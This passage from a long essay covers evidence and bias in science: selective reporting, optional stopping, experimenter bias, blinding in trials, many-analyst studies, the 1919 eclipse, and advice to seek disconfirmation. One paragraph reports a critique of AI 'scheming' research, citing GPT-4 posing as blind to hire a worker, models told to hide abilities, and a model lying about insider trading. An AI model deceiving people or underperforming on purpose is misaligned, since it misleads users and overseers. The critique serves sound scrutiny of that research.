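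There is also a philosophical exception, which depends on what counts as evidence. Some philosophers think that if you see a red wall in normal light, your evidence proves that it is red, but if you see a white wall under red light, you lack that proof and cannot tell that you lack it. A friend could paint a wall red if you are popular, and shine a red light on a white wall if you are not. On this view, looking at the wall might prove that you are popular but could never count as evidence that you are not. Salow finds this absurd and concludes that people must always be able to tell from their evidence what evidence they have.

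In *The Value of Biased Information*, Das (2023) explores what follows if these philosophers are right. Suppose you are 99 per cent sure that a wall is red and made of sandalwood. You give a 0.5 per cent chance to each of two tricks: the wall is white sandalwood under a red light, or it is red but made of ordinary wood with sandalwood perfume on it. You look at the wall and smell it. On this view of evidence, if the wall is as it seems, your confidence should rise to 100 per cent. If one of your senses is fooled, the other still rules out the other trick, and your confidence should rise to about 99.5 per cent. You become more confident whatever happens, and Das argues that it can then be irrational to accept free evidence. This matters less in a laboratory if scientists treat an instrument's reading as their evidence and infer from it whatever the instrument measures.

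### What the reader does not know

Readers of an experiment's results have less protection, because they may not know how the researcher chose what to report. Suppose the doctor treats ten patients who have the serious disease and tells a reader only about those who recover. If the drug is useless, about three will recover anyway. A reader who thinks she treated only these three will raise his probability that the drug works from 0.3 to 0.92. If he knew about the seven failures, he would lower it almost to zero.

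Reporting only successes is harmless if the reader knows the rule for reporting. If he knows that the doctor will treat one patient and write to him only if that patient recovers, he will learn of a failure when no letter comes. If he knows instead that she will treat ten and write if any of them recovers, he will learn almost nothing from a letter. Even without the drug, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of the ten would recover, so he should raise his probability that the drug works only from 0.3 to 0.31. If she treated ten patients but he believes she treated one, he will mistakenly raise it to 0.56.

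Researchers get a similar effect by measuring many outcomes. A significance test at the 5 per cent level rejects a true null hypothesis one time in twenty. If a researcher runs ten independent tests of true null hypotheses, the chance that none gives a false positive is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 40 per cent. With twenty tests, that chance rises to about 64 per cent.

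This changes how much a success can support a theory. If the researcher named one outcome beforehand and a useless drug would succeed on it 5 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio for a success can be as high as 20. If she would have claimed a success on any of the ten, the ratio is at most 2.5 for a reader who learns only that she claimed one, because a useless drug would succeed on at least one outcome 40 per cent of the time. A ratio of 20 would raise the theory's probability from 0.3 to 0.90, while a ratio of 2.5 would raise it to 0.52. Testing each outcome at the 0.5 per cent level would bring the overall chance of a false positive back to about 5 per cent, but the researcher would then miss more real effects.

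### Stopping when the result is favourable

A researcher can also let the results so far decide when she stops collecting data, which statisticians call optional stopping. Suppose she tests whether a treatment has any effect, checks the result after each observation and stops as soon as it is significant at the 5 per cent level. The psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman and the statistician Leonard Savage wrote in 1963 that she is certain to reject the null hypothesis eventually, even if the treatment has no effect (quoted in Mayo 2025, *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs*).

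The test rejects the null hypothesis when the average result is at least about two standard errors from zero. If the treatment does nothing, there is a 5 per cent chance of this after 100 observations. At 10,000 observations, the first 100 hardly affect the average, so the researcher has an almost independent 5 per cent chance of rejecting the null. She gets another at a million, and so on, so if she keeps going she must eventually get a false positive, though it may take a very long time. If she tests the data twice at equal intervals, her chance of a false positive is about 8 per cent, rising to 19 per cent with ten tests and 37 per cent with a hundred.

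A researcher who waits for a high likelihood ratio has no such guarantee. Suppose she is comparing two hypotheses, each giving a definite probability to every possible series of results. She keeps collecting data until they are at least k times as probable under the false hypothesis as under the true one.

1. List every series of results that would make her stop.
2. Each series is at most 1/k times as probable under the true hypothesis as under the false one.
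3. Only one of them can happen, so under the false hypothesis their probabilities add up to at most 1.
4. Under the true hypothesis, they therefore add up to at most 1/k.

If the doctor's drug is useless, the chance that she will ever get a ratio of 20 in its favour is at most 5 per cent, however many patients she treats. The actual chance is about 3.4 per cent, most of which comes from the possibility that the first three patients all recover.

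Salow gives an example in which a researcher is certain to get the result she is waiting for. She wants to know whether a coin is fair or biased towards heads, and begins by thinking the two equally likely. If biased, the coin would land heads three times in four. She tosses it until heads are ahead. This is bound to happen eventually, but it does not always support bias.

| Tosses until heads are ahead | Chance if the coin is fair | Chance if it is biased | Probability of bias afterwards |
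|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 14.1% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 6.3% | 5.3% | 0.46 |
| 7 or more | 31.3% | 5.7% | 0.15 |

The experimenter has about a 76 per cent chance of getting a result that favours the coin being biased, but such a result can raise her probability that it is biased to at most 0.60. If heads take a long time to get ahead, the coin is probably fair. The average of her possible posteriors is 0.5.

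Something similar happens to a researcher who waits for a significant result, because a result at the 5 per cent threshold is weaker evidence for an effect in a larger sample. Suppose the size of any real effect is drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, with the same spread as single observations. A result exactly at the threshold then favours an effect by 1.7 to 1 after ten observations, but favours no effect by 1.5 to 1 after a hundred and by about 15 to 1 after ten thousand. With that much data, a real effect would nearly always have produced an average many standard errors from zero.

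The limit of 1/k does not apply if the researcher chooses the alternative hypothesis after seeing the data. Whatever average she gets, some effect size fits it perfectly. If she compares that effect with no effect and keeps collecting data, the ratio will eventually exceed any value she likes. Mayo (2012), in *StatSci and PhilSci*, points out that letting a researcher search for the best-fitting hypothesis raises the same problem as letting her choose when to stop.

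Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1996), in *When Several Bayesians Agree That There Will Be No Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion*, prove that under certain conditions a Bayesian cannot design an experiment that is certain to make a hypothesis less probable. The important condition is that the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities must add up to the probability that one of them is true. They also consider an onlooker who agrees with the researcher about how the data arise but has a different prior.

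In 1962 the statistician Peter Armitage described a case that seems to be an exception to this result. Suppose a Bayesian treats every possible size of effect as equally likely. If she collects data until the average is two standard errors from zero, she is certain to get a 95 per cent interval that excludes zero, even if zero is the true value. Mayo uses this against Bayesians who ignore stopping rules. They can reply that equal weights over an infinite range do not add up to 1, so this is not a real probability distribution. That reply is not enough, because a Bayesian who spreads her belief smoothly over any range of values gives no probability to any single value, so she was certain from the start that the effect was not exactly zero. If she thinks it might be, she should give that possibility a positive prior and decide beforehand how likely different effects would be if there is one,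 and the limit of 1/k then applies.

### The dispute over stopping rules

Edwards, Lindman and Savage held that a researcher's reason for stopping data collection doesn't change what the data mean. She may be tired, get a phone call, be unable to afford to go on, or think she has enough to prove her point. According to *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018), Savage thought this idea "patently wrong" when he first heard it in 1952, but later found it "so patently right" that he could scarcely believe anyone resisted it.

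*The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability* (Fletcher, 2023) gives an example with fruit flies. Two researchers each catch 12 flies, nine with white eyes and three with red. The first had planned to catch 12, and the second had planned to continue until she had three with red eyes. Both test the hypothesis that the two colours are equally common by calculating the chance of nine or more white-eyed flies if it is true. The chance is about 0.07 for the first researcher and about 0.03 for the second, so only the second researcher's result is significant at the 5 per cent level.

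The figures differ because the two plans allowed different results. One researcher could never have caught more than 12 white-eyed flies, while the other might have caught any number. But if θ is the true proportion of white-eyed flies, the probability of the actual result is 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under one plan and 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the other. The 220 and the 55 cancel in the likelihood ratio between any two values of θ, so both researchers get the same ratios. A Bayesian therefore thinks they have the same evidence, and finds it strange that the strength of evidence should depend on flies that nobody caught.

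Critics of significance tests also complain that the stopping rule is only an intention in the researcher's head. Mayo replies that researchers choose every part of an experiment intentionally, including the sample size, and that the stopping rule objectively affects how often the procedure goes wrong. She is concerned with the individual experiment as well as with error rates over many. In her 2024 lecture slides, she objects that a researcher who stops because the data look good has not done a good job of avoiding a mistake in the case at hand. On her account, the claim "there is an effect" has then passed a test with little or no severity.

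James Berger and Robert Wolpert tried to show that this view leads to absurdity. A researcher who planned 100 observations and got a significant result might have continued if the result had not been significant, perhaps only if she had won another grant. They argued that a follower of Mayo's approach would have to include the chance that she would have continued. Mayo answers that only what the researcher actually did matters. Someone who honestly stops at a planned 100 with a significance level of 0.02 may report 0.02, even if a non-significant result would have tempted her to cheat. This answer works if there was a clear plan, but without one it is harder to say which results were possible. A reader who commented on Mayo's post objected that people who disagree about this will calculate different figures.

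The Bayesian side also has a practical argument. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) agrees that optional stopping is cheating when researchers use significance tests, but it recommends the Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio that averages over the possible sizes of an effect. It argues that a researcher who reports a Bayes factor cannot fool anybody by hiding her stopping rule. This is true only if she reports all her data and readers accept the weight she gave each possible effect size.

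Bayesians do take account of a stopping rule when it carries information that the reported data do not. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) imagines a researcher, Beth, who may have chosen her rule because of a pilot experiment that she has not reported. If so, her reader, Karen, can learn something from the rule that she could not learn from the reported data. The article suggests that many of the cases that worry users of significance tests should worry Bayesians too.

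Fletcher tries to restate Mayo's objection without assuming the value of significance tests. Fletcher calls an experiment unreliable if it has a high chance of confirming a false hypothesis. Anyone who ignores stopping rules must sometimes treat an unreliable experiment as equal to a reliable one. In the coin example, a fair coin will produce some support for bias 62.5 per cent of the time. A Bayesian can accept this because the support is always weak, and because false support of strength k can occur in at most one in k experiments. Andrew Backe takes a middle position, arguing that the stopping rule matters when scientists judge beforehand how well an experiment will distinguish between hypotheses, and that both sides should reject some rules at that stage.

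The two sides disagree only about what a reader with the full data should conclude. Suppose a reader learns that a result was significant, but not how many observations it took. If the researcher was always going to continue until she got a significant result, she would have sent the same report whether or not the treatment worked. The report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even a Bayesian who thinks stopping rules are irrelevant should learn nothing from it about whether the treatment works.

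## Whether researchers' beliefs change what their experiments find

Researchers have looked for evidence that scientists' beliefs affect how they design studies, handle their subjects, take measurements and analyse data.

### Designing the study

For *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (2020), Justin Landy and colleagues asked 15 research teams to design their own studies of the same five questions about moral judgement, negotiation and unconscious attitudes. They then randomly assigned more than 15,000 people to the different versions, so large differences between the results had to come from the materials. For four of the five hypotheses, some teams' materials produced a significant effect in one direction and other teams' produced one in the opposite direction. Even for the hypothesis with the narrowest spread, the estimates ran from −0.37 to +0.26 standard deviations.

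This does not show that each team found what it believed, because two teams with the same opinion may still write different questions, and a team may write a poor set by accident. But Landy and colleagues also asked other scientists to predict the results, and the predictions correlated with the actual results, even among versions that tested the same hypothesis. So scientists can tell, to some extent, which version of a study is likely to succeed. A researcher who wanted a success could run only that version, and her readers would not know that an equally reasonable design might have given the opposite answer.

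### Handling the subjects

In the early 1960s, the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave students rats to test in a maze. They told some students that their rats were bred to be good at mazes, and others that theirs were bred to be bad at them. In fact, all the rats were ordinary and had been assigned at random. Students who thought their rats were bred to be good at mazes recorded better performances. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) cites this result as early evidence of bias.

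The rats did not differ, so the students' beliefs probably caused the difference in results. Students may have scored the supposedly bright rats more generously, or they may have handled those rats more gently, so that the rats really did learn faster. A second observer who did not know which rats were which could have corrected the scores, but not the effects of the handling.

Animals can also respond to signals that people do not know they are giving. In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof the right number of times. Investigators then found that his trainer was unknowingly cueing him by breathing out. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers made the same mistake when they tried to teach language to apes.

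In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner took in an infant chimpanzee, Washoe, and raised her much like a child. She learned 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which people took as a name she had invented, though she may have been naming the water and then the bird. To judge between these explanations, you would need to know how often she combined two signs and produced nonsense. According to Summerfield and colleagues, researchers in this field recorded the most impressive feats without working out how often they would happen by chance. Collaborators repeatedly accused Francine Patterson, who taught a gorilla called Koko and referred to herself as Koko's mother, of reading too much into the signs and picking out the best stories for the press.

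Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, began with similar hopes for his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and imagined taking him to Africa to interpret for wild chimpanzees. But when Terrace counted Nim's signs and studied videotapes of him with his teachers, he found that the teachers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the signs they expected. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, began "Give orange me give eat orange" and went on in the same way. Terrace concluded that Nim had not learned grammar, and might have learned only that people would feed or tickle him if he kept signing. After he published this, funders withdrew their money from the whole field.

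Terrace wanted Nim to succeed but concluded that Nim had not, because he had kept a record that included the failures. So it is hard to blame the field's mistakes on hope alone. The Gardners and Patterson were attached to their apes and also kept few systematic records, so we cannot tell from their work how much harm the attachment did and how much the poor records did.

Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, offer this history as a warning to researchers who study whether AI systems "scheme", meaning secretly pursue goals that people do not want. They criticise this research for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and exaggerating results. In one widely repeated story, OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a worker to solve an online puzzle meant to keep out machines, and claimed to be a blind person. People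 who repeat it often omit that a researcher suggested the hiring website and did the browsing. In another study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and then warned that models could hide their abilities, but the result may show only that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suspect that motivated reasoning plays a part, because a small, close-knit group wrote most of the papers and already believed that very powerful AI might arrive soon. This is evidence that the researchers share a belief, but not that the belief changed their results. Summerfield and colleagues do not deny that AI systems may scheme, and they consider some of the studies well done. Some researchers also claimed less than their critics imply. Those who reported that a model had lied about insider trading presented their single example only as proof that this can happen,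 which one well-documented case is enough to show.

Human volunteers may respond to an experimenter's manner too. In the 1990s the psychologist Richard Wiseman, who doubted that people can sense an unseen stare, and Marilyn Schlitz, who thought they can, ran the same experiment in the same laboratory. Each watched volunteers in another room over closed-circuit television at randomly chosen times, while equipment recorded the electrical conductance of the volunteers' skin, which rises when people are aroused. Schlitz's volunteers reacted differently when she was staring at them, and Wiseman's did not. Biased readings probably don't explain the difference, because a machine took the measurements. Perhaps Schlitz put her volunteers in a more responsive mood, but chance is a simpler explanation. If nobody can sense a stare and two experimenters each test for it at the 5 per cent level, at least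 one will get a significant result about 10 per cent of the time. A later joint study did not reproduce the difference between their results.

### Measuring with and without blinding

*Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, an article on animal behaviour research, cites several psychology studies in which two thirds of recording errors favoured the observer's hypothesis. Careless but neutral observers would have made about half of their errors in that direction. The effect on the results depends on how many errors there are. If observers get 1 record in 100 wrong, and two thirds of those errors favour the hypothesis, the total shifts by only about a third of 1 per cent.

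Scientists can prevent such errors from favouring the hypothesis by blinding the observer, or not telling her which animals or patients had the treatment. Holman and colleagues found 93 pairs of published experiments in evolutionary biology, each with one blind and one unblinded study of similar questions. They worked out the size of each effect without knowing which kind of study it came from. In 53 of the 83 pairs that reported enough data, the unblinded study had the larger effect. After allowing for some other differences, they estimated that a lack of blinding increased effects by about 27 per cent, though their data were also compatible with hardly any increase or with one nearly twice as large.

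Biologists who work blind may also be more careful in other ways. The blind studies in the sample had 66 subjects on average and the others had 39, a difference that could just about be due to chance. If journals prefer significant results, small studies will tend to report larger effects whether or not anyone was biased, because in a small sample only a large effect is significant. Holman and colleagues also used a computer to search thousands of papers from across the life sciences. Papers that did not seem to be blind contained a higher share of significant results, but the researchers found no clear difference among papers that gave exact significance levels.

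A more direct method is to have two people assess the same patients. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected clinical trials in which one assessor knew which patients had received the treatment and another did not. The assessors who knew reported larger benefits. The quality of the trial cannot explain this difference, since both assessors judged the same patients in the same trial.

*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of such research, compares blinded and unblinded assessors on outcomes that require judgement. For outcomes with two possibilities, such as whether a patient has improved, the odds ratio found by unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the one found by blinded assessors (95 per cent interval 0.43 to 0.96). Suppose that half of the untreated patients do badly, and that blinded assessors find the treatment reduces the odds of doing badly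 by a fifth. Blinded assessors would then judge that 44 per cent of treated patients did badly, and unblinded assessors about 34 per cent. On measurement scales, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations. *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* reports that they did so by rating treated patients too highly, not by underrating the others.

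Hróbjartsson also took part in the largest study with contrary results. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, examined 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, each of which pools trials of similar treatments. Every meta-analysis included trials with and without blinding, so they compared the two kinds within each one and then averaged the differences. In the table, a ratio below 1 means that estimated benefits were larger in trials without blinding.

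| People who did or did not know the treatment | Outcome | Trials | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Patients' own reports | 132 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 1.34 |
| Patients | Reports by blinded observers | 95 | 0.98 | 0.69 to 1.39 |
| Healthcare staff | Staff decisions, such as readmission | 173 | 1.01 | 0.84 to 1.19 |
| Healthcare staff | Reports by blinded observers or patients | 91 | 0.97 | 0.64 to 1.45 |
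| Observers | Observers' subjective judgements | 397 | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.18 |

None of these ratios is clearly different from 1. Unblinded observers also did not seem to exaggerate more when the outcome depended more on their judgement. The ratio was 0.94 for the least subjective of these outcomes and 1.10 for the most subjective, the opposite of what observer bias would be expected to produce, though the intervals were wide.

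Misclassification is a more plausible explanation for the result than other differences between trials with and without blinding. Moustgaard and colleagues often had to infer who was blinded from brief descriptions in the published reports, and putting some trials in the wrong group would make the two groups look more alike than they were. The other differences do not easily explain the result, because trials with blinded observers were also better at concealing which treatment the next patient would get. The unblinded trials should therefore have looked worse even if blinding made no difference.

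Hróbjartsson's earlier trials may also be unusual, because investigators may use two sets of assessors when they expect the unblinded ones to be unreliable. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies and put more trust in comparisons within trials than between them. The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because the interval for Hróbjartsson's two-outcome trials and the one for observers in the table overlap between 0.86 and 0.96. Both are therefore compatible with an average exaggeration of 4 to 14 per cent. Observers who know the treatment probably exaggerate its effect in some trials, but there is no good evidence that they do so by a third in the typical trial.

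Knowing who received which treatment may affect what doctors and patients report more than what separate assessors report. According to the review *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, patients who knew their treatment exaggerated its benefits by 0.56 standard deviations. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* looked at side effects in 858 trials and found no difference between blinded and unblinded assessors, with a ratio of 1.00 (interval 0.94 to 1.07). But when doctors and nurses knew who was taking the drug, the odds ratio for harm was about a third lower, at least when the analysis excluded trials that recorded no harms. One possible reason is that staff who trust a drug are slower to blame it for a patient's symptoms.

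### Analysing the same data

After collecting data, a researcher still has to decide how to analyse them. Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke gave 158 researchers in 71 teams the same survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams' 1,253 estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The organisers concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences.

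Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, drew a different conclusion from the same experiment. They pointed out that the first analysis compared teams while holding their statistical choices constant. If belief affects results through those choices, this method hides the effect. Similarly, comparing only drivers who travel at the same speed would not show whether people in a hurry arrive sooner.

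Before any adjustment, the average estimate was 0.014 for teams that favoured immigration, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for teams that opposed it. The contrast was clearer among significant results, as 11.9 per cent of the opposed teams' estimates were significantly negative, compared with 2.8 per cent of those from teams in favour. After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, experience and size, the gap between the average estimates of these two groups grew from 0.033 to a statistically significant 0.085.

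They traced about two thirds of this gap to five choices. For example, a team could measure immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country or the number arriving each year, and could combine attitudes to different social programmes into one score or analyse them separately. Other participants had graded the teams' methods without seeing the results. These graders gave moderate teams the highest marks on average, and teams that favoured immigration the lowest.

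Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) soon challenged this finding in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They reproduced the figures but argued that they depended on how Borjas and Breznau had sorted the teams by discipline. Four teams were each alone in their category. A statistical model that gives every discipline its own baseline will fit the baseline of a one-team discipline to whatever that team found, so the team cannot affect the estimate for ideology. These four teams had contributed 80 estimates, which went against the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories so that these estimates counted, the effect of ideology was no longer significant. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, which sides with them, reports that they analysed the data in 84 ways and that only the original analysis and two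 close variants gave a significant effect.

Borjas and Breznau (2026) replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that there was no coding error and no reason to change their conclusions. They had also run 883 analyses for the original article and found an effect in 88 per cent of them, using a looser threshold of 10 per cent. Each side therefore has a large set of analyses that mostly support it, but chose that set itself.

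The case for bias here is weak. The unadjusted gap is small, only nine teams opposed immigration, and the effect depends heavily on an adjustment whose details are in dispute. Borjas and Breznau describe their evidence as exploratory. It is also unclear which answer the researchers would have wanted, since, as a reader of the blog post remarked, some libertarians favour immigration partly because it might reduce support for welfare programmes. In Borjas and Breznau's main analysis, ideology and all the adjustments together account for only about 7 per cent of the variation between estimates, so researchers who agreed about immigration still got very different answers from the same data.

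### The 1919 eclipse photographs

Popper used the 1919 eclipse test as his model of a risky test, but historians have accused Eddington of discarding photographs of the eclipse because they conflicted with Einstein's theory. In *Not Only Because of Theory*, Kennefick (2007) examined the astronomers' letters and worksheets and concluded that the accusation is wrong.

Eddington observed the eclipse from the island of Principe, off West Africa, and a team from the Royal Greenwich Observatory observed it from Sobral, Brazil, with two instruments. Einstein's theory predicted that starlight passing the edge of the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the "Newtonian" figure of 0.87. The three instruments produced different measurements. In 1978, staff at the Greenwich observatory remeasured the surviving photographs with modern equipment.

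| Instrument | Result published after the eclipse | Result from the 1978 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Four-inch lens, Sobral | 1.98 | 1.90 ± 0.11 |
| Astrographic (wide-field) lens, Sobral | 0.93 | 1.55 ± 0.34 |
| Astrographic lens, Principe | 1.61 | Photographs apparently lost |

The astronomers set aside the 0.93, which agreed with Newton, and kept Eddington's 1.61, although clouds had left him with only two usable photographs showing five stars each. Eddington believed Einstein's theory before he set out. He was also a pacifist who hoped that a British test of a German theory would help to reconcile the two countries' scientists. In 1980, John Earman and Clark Glymour suggested that he may have had poor grounds for rejecting the Sobral photographs. Later writers left out Earman and Glymour's qualifications, and an online book review eventually called Eddington "a dab hand at faking results".

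Kennefick mainly replies that Eddington did not make the decision to reject the astrographic results. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, directed the work on the Sobral photographs at Greenwich, and the note rejecting those results appears to be in his handwriting. Eddington was in Cambridge and learned of the four-inch result by letter. Dyson doubted Einstein's theory, and wrote to an American astronomer in 1920 that the result "was contrary to my expectations". In a draft of the report, Dyson even averaged the two Sobral results to get 1.83, close to Einstein's figure. Eddington objected that he could not justify combining two results that plainly disagreed, "particularly because it makes the mean come so near the truth". He evidently had no doubt that Einstein's figure was right, but he opposed the averaging even though it would have supported that figure.

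Dyson also had a technical reason for distrusting the 0.93. The astrographic lens had gone out of focus during the eclipse, perhaps because the sun had heated the mirror that directed light into it. A change in magnification between the eclipse photographs and the later comparison photographs would also shift the stars outwards. Astronomers can tell the two effects apart because the shift from gravity shrinks with distance from the sun, while the shift from magnification grows. But this takes accurate positions for several stars, and the Greenwich team had measured these blurred images in only one direction. Their calculation attributed much of the shift to magnification. When they assumed that the magnification had not changed, the photographs gave 1.52. They mentioned this figure in their report but could not prove the assumption. The 1978 measurements, which used both directions, gave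 a figure close to 1.52.

The people who made the later measurements knew what the answer was supposed to be, as did most astronomers who photographed later eclipses. The physicist Dennis Sciama suspected that their results would have varied more if they had not known. Dyson, too, knew both predictions and the result from the four-inch lens when he rejected the other photographs. He was sceptical about Einstein, but what he expected the instruments to show could still have influenced him. However, his observers had noticed the bad focus in Brazil, before anyone at Greenwich measured the star positions, so he did not invent the problem to reject an unwelcome result.

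Kennefick accepts that Eddington's belief may have made him keen to get a result from Principe photographs that another astronomer would have thrown away. If we leave out those photographs too, only the result from the four-inch lens remains, and at 1.98 it is far closer to Einstein's prediction than to Newton's.

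## Whether setting out to disconfirm works better

Popper and Platt advised scientists to look for results that would refute their own hypotheses. Starting in the 1970s, psychologists tested this advice by giving it to some people but not others, then comparing how well both groups solved the same problem. The advice often made little difference, and on one complicated problem it made people do worse.

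### Telling people to disconfirm

Clifford Mynatt, Michael Doherty and Ryan Tweney, psychologists at Bowling Green State University, built a simulated universe on a computer. Participants fired particles across the screen and tried to discover the universe's laws of motion. In the first version, from 1977, the psychologists told some participants to try to confirm their hypotheses and others to try to disconfirm them, and gave the rest no strategy. Whatever their instructions, participants mostly chose experiments that could not test the alternatives to their hypothesis. But when a result plainly contradicted a hypothesis, they usually gave it up.

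*When Falsification Fails*, by Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt, describes a 1978 follow-up with a more complicated universe. It had 27 objects of various shapes, sizes and brightnesses on nine screens, and invisible boundaries around two thirds of them deflected the particles. Half of the participants received long instructions on Platt's strong inference and the logic of falsification, but participants still mostly used confirming strategies. A few readily dropped their hypotheses when results went against them, and they ended up further from the laws than when they started.

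Garavan and colleagues later gave 20 science students an even larger universe, with 55 objects. Students who were told to think of several hypotheses and try to refute them did significantly worse than students who received no such instructions. In this universe, every object except the grey ones had a boundary. A student might guess that only white objects deflect particles, and then see a black one do it. Her hypothesis is false, but if she drops it completely, she also loses the correct idea that brightness matters. The experiment was small, and because it combined two pieces of advice, we cannot tell which one made students do worse.

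Simpler problems gave mixed results. In 1980 Tweney and colleagues told people working on Wason's 2-4-6 task to try to disconfirm their guesses. The participants tried more sets of numbers that did not fit their guesses, but were no more likely to find the rule. Teaching people to consider several hypotheses did not help either.

One reason is that a person can follow the advice and still learn little. Suppose she thinks the rule is "even numbers going up by two". Neither 6, 4, 2 nor 1, 7, 23 fits her guess. If she tries 6, 4, 2, she will get the "no" she expected. Only 1, 7, 23 will get a "yes" and refute her guess. She can't know from the instruction to disconfirm which set to try, because that depends on where her guess is wrong.

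Gorman, Stafford and Gorman showed this in *Disconfirmation and Dual Hypotheses on a More Difficult Version* (1987) with a broader rule, which any three numbers fitted as long as they were all different. People told to disconfirm tried more sets that conflicted with their guesses, but they could not find the evidence they needed and did not do significantly better than the others. Nearly every set gets a "yes" under this rule, since three numbers picked at random from 1 to 100 have only about a 3 per cent chance of including a repeat. So someone could correctly reject one narrow rule after another and end up believing that any three numbers will do.

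Other instructions were designed to change the reasons people might have for running positive tests. Klayman and Ha's analysis implies that people should run fewer of them when the effect is common, or when overlooking a case would have serious consequences. In *Assessing impact of instruction treatments on positive test selection in hypothesis testing*, Carruth (2008) told people that one of these conditions applied, or gave them an alternative hypothesis. The instructions had no effect on how many positive tests people chose, in an analysis of 159 people that excluded 24 others who had failed simple check questions. This supports Klayman and Ha's suggestion that people run positive tests by habit, without working out whether they suit the problem.

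Advice to disconfirm has sometimes worked, though. According to *A Comparison of Disconfirmatory, Confirmatory and Control Strategies on Wason's 2-4-6 Task* (1984), the only earlier success had come from groups working together on a new problem. In that earlier study, Michael Gorman and colleagues asked players to find the rule that made some cards right and others wrong. Players advised to choose cards they expected to be wrong did better. They were also told to look for a pattern in the wrong cards, so they knew how to use the ones they found.

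A critical partner can have the same effect as advice to disconfirm. *Factors That Affect Confirmation Bias and Success in a Hypothesis Testing Task* reports another card-game experiment, in which some people were advised to disconfirm, some had a partner who acted as a critic, and some had both. All three groups found more rules than people with no strategy, but having both was no better than having one. The critics seemed to help by playing more informative cards, and perhaps by making their partners less confident. In this experiment and a companion one, having a critic more than doubled the rate at which people found the rules.

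### Two rules instead of one

People did much better at Wason's task when Tweney and colleagues described it differently. They told people that there were two rules to find, called DAX and MED. Every set of three numbers belonged to one or the other, and 2, 4, 6 was a DAX. People heard "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". The DAX rule was Wason's original rule, that the numbers increase, and all other sets were MED. People therefore received the same information as before, but 60 per cent got the DAX rule right at their first attempt, compared with about 20 per cent in the usual version. In Gorman's harder task, where the numbers only had to be different, 88 per cent of people looking for two rules succeeded, compared with 21 per cent of those looking for one.

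These people succeeded without trying harder to refute their hypotheses. In Tweney's experiment, they ran fewer disconfirming tests than people who had been looking for one rule. They mostly tried to confirm, but they had two hypotheses to confirm. Suppose someone thinks DAX numbers go up by two and MED numbers go up by some other amount. To confirm her idea about MED, she tries 1, 4, 7. The answer is "DAX", which refutes her guess about both rules. By trying to confirm her MED rule, she has run a negative test of her DAX rule. Sets that would only have been called wrong in the original task are also now examples of a rule she is trying to find.

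Having two names is not enough alone. Maggie Gale and Linden Ball gave people one example of each rule at the start and varied the MED example. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) reports that about 75 per cent succeeded when the MED example was 6, 4, 2, about 34 per cent when it was 9, 8, 1, and about 20 per cent when it was 4, 4, 4. The set 6, 4, 2 differs from 2, 4, 6 only in direction, so it draws attention to the one property that matters. The set 9, 8, 1 also goes down, but it differs from 2, 4, 6 in several other ways.

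Branchini and colleagues tried to get people to make this comparison for themselves. They asked some participants to list the properties of 2, 4, 6, think of the opposite of each and use the opposites in their tests. A second group only listed the properties, and a third had no training. Thinking in opposites nearly doubled the success rate. These participants tried no more sets than the others, but they repeated the same hypothesis less often and were more aware that the numbers could go down as well as up. The advice worked better than a general instruction to disconfirm because it suggested particular tests. It would help less when the property that matters has no obvious opposite.

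Both methods help some language models too. *Failing to Falsify* (April 2026) tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 on a game like Wason's. Each opening set of numbers fitted four plausible rules, and a model could run up to 45 tests. Three of the models played both with and without a stage of written reasoning, which made eleven set-ups. Failure rates ranged from 27 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 94 per cent for a small model, Qwen3-8B, without the reasoning stage. In the six set-ups with reasoning, asking for two rules or for opposites reduced the average failure rate from 58 to 44 per cent. Without reasoning, asking for opposites reduced the average slightly, and asking for two rules raised it. The hidden rules were generally broad, like Wason's, so it was especially useful to test numbers that did not fit the model's own guess. But models could also succeed in other ways, since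 the three models solved more games when they could reason first, even though a smaller share of their tests were of this kind.

### When some of the answers are wrong

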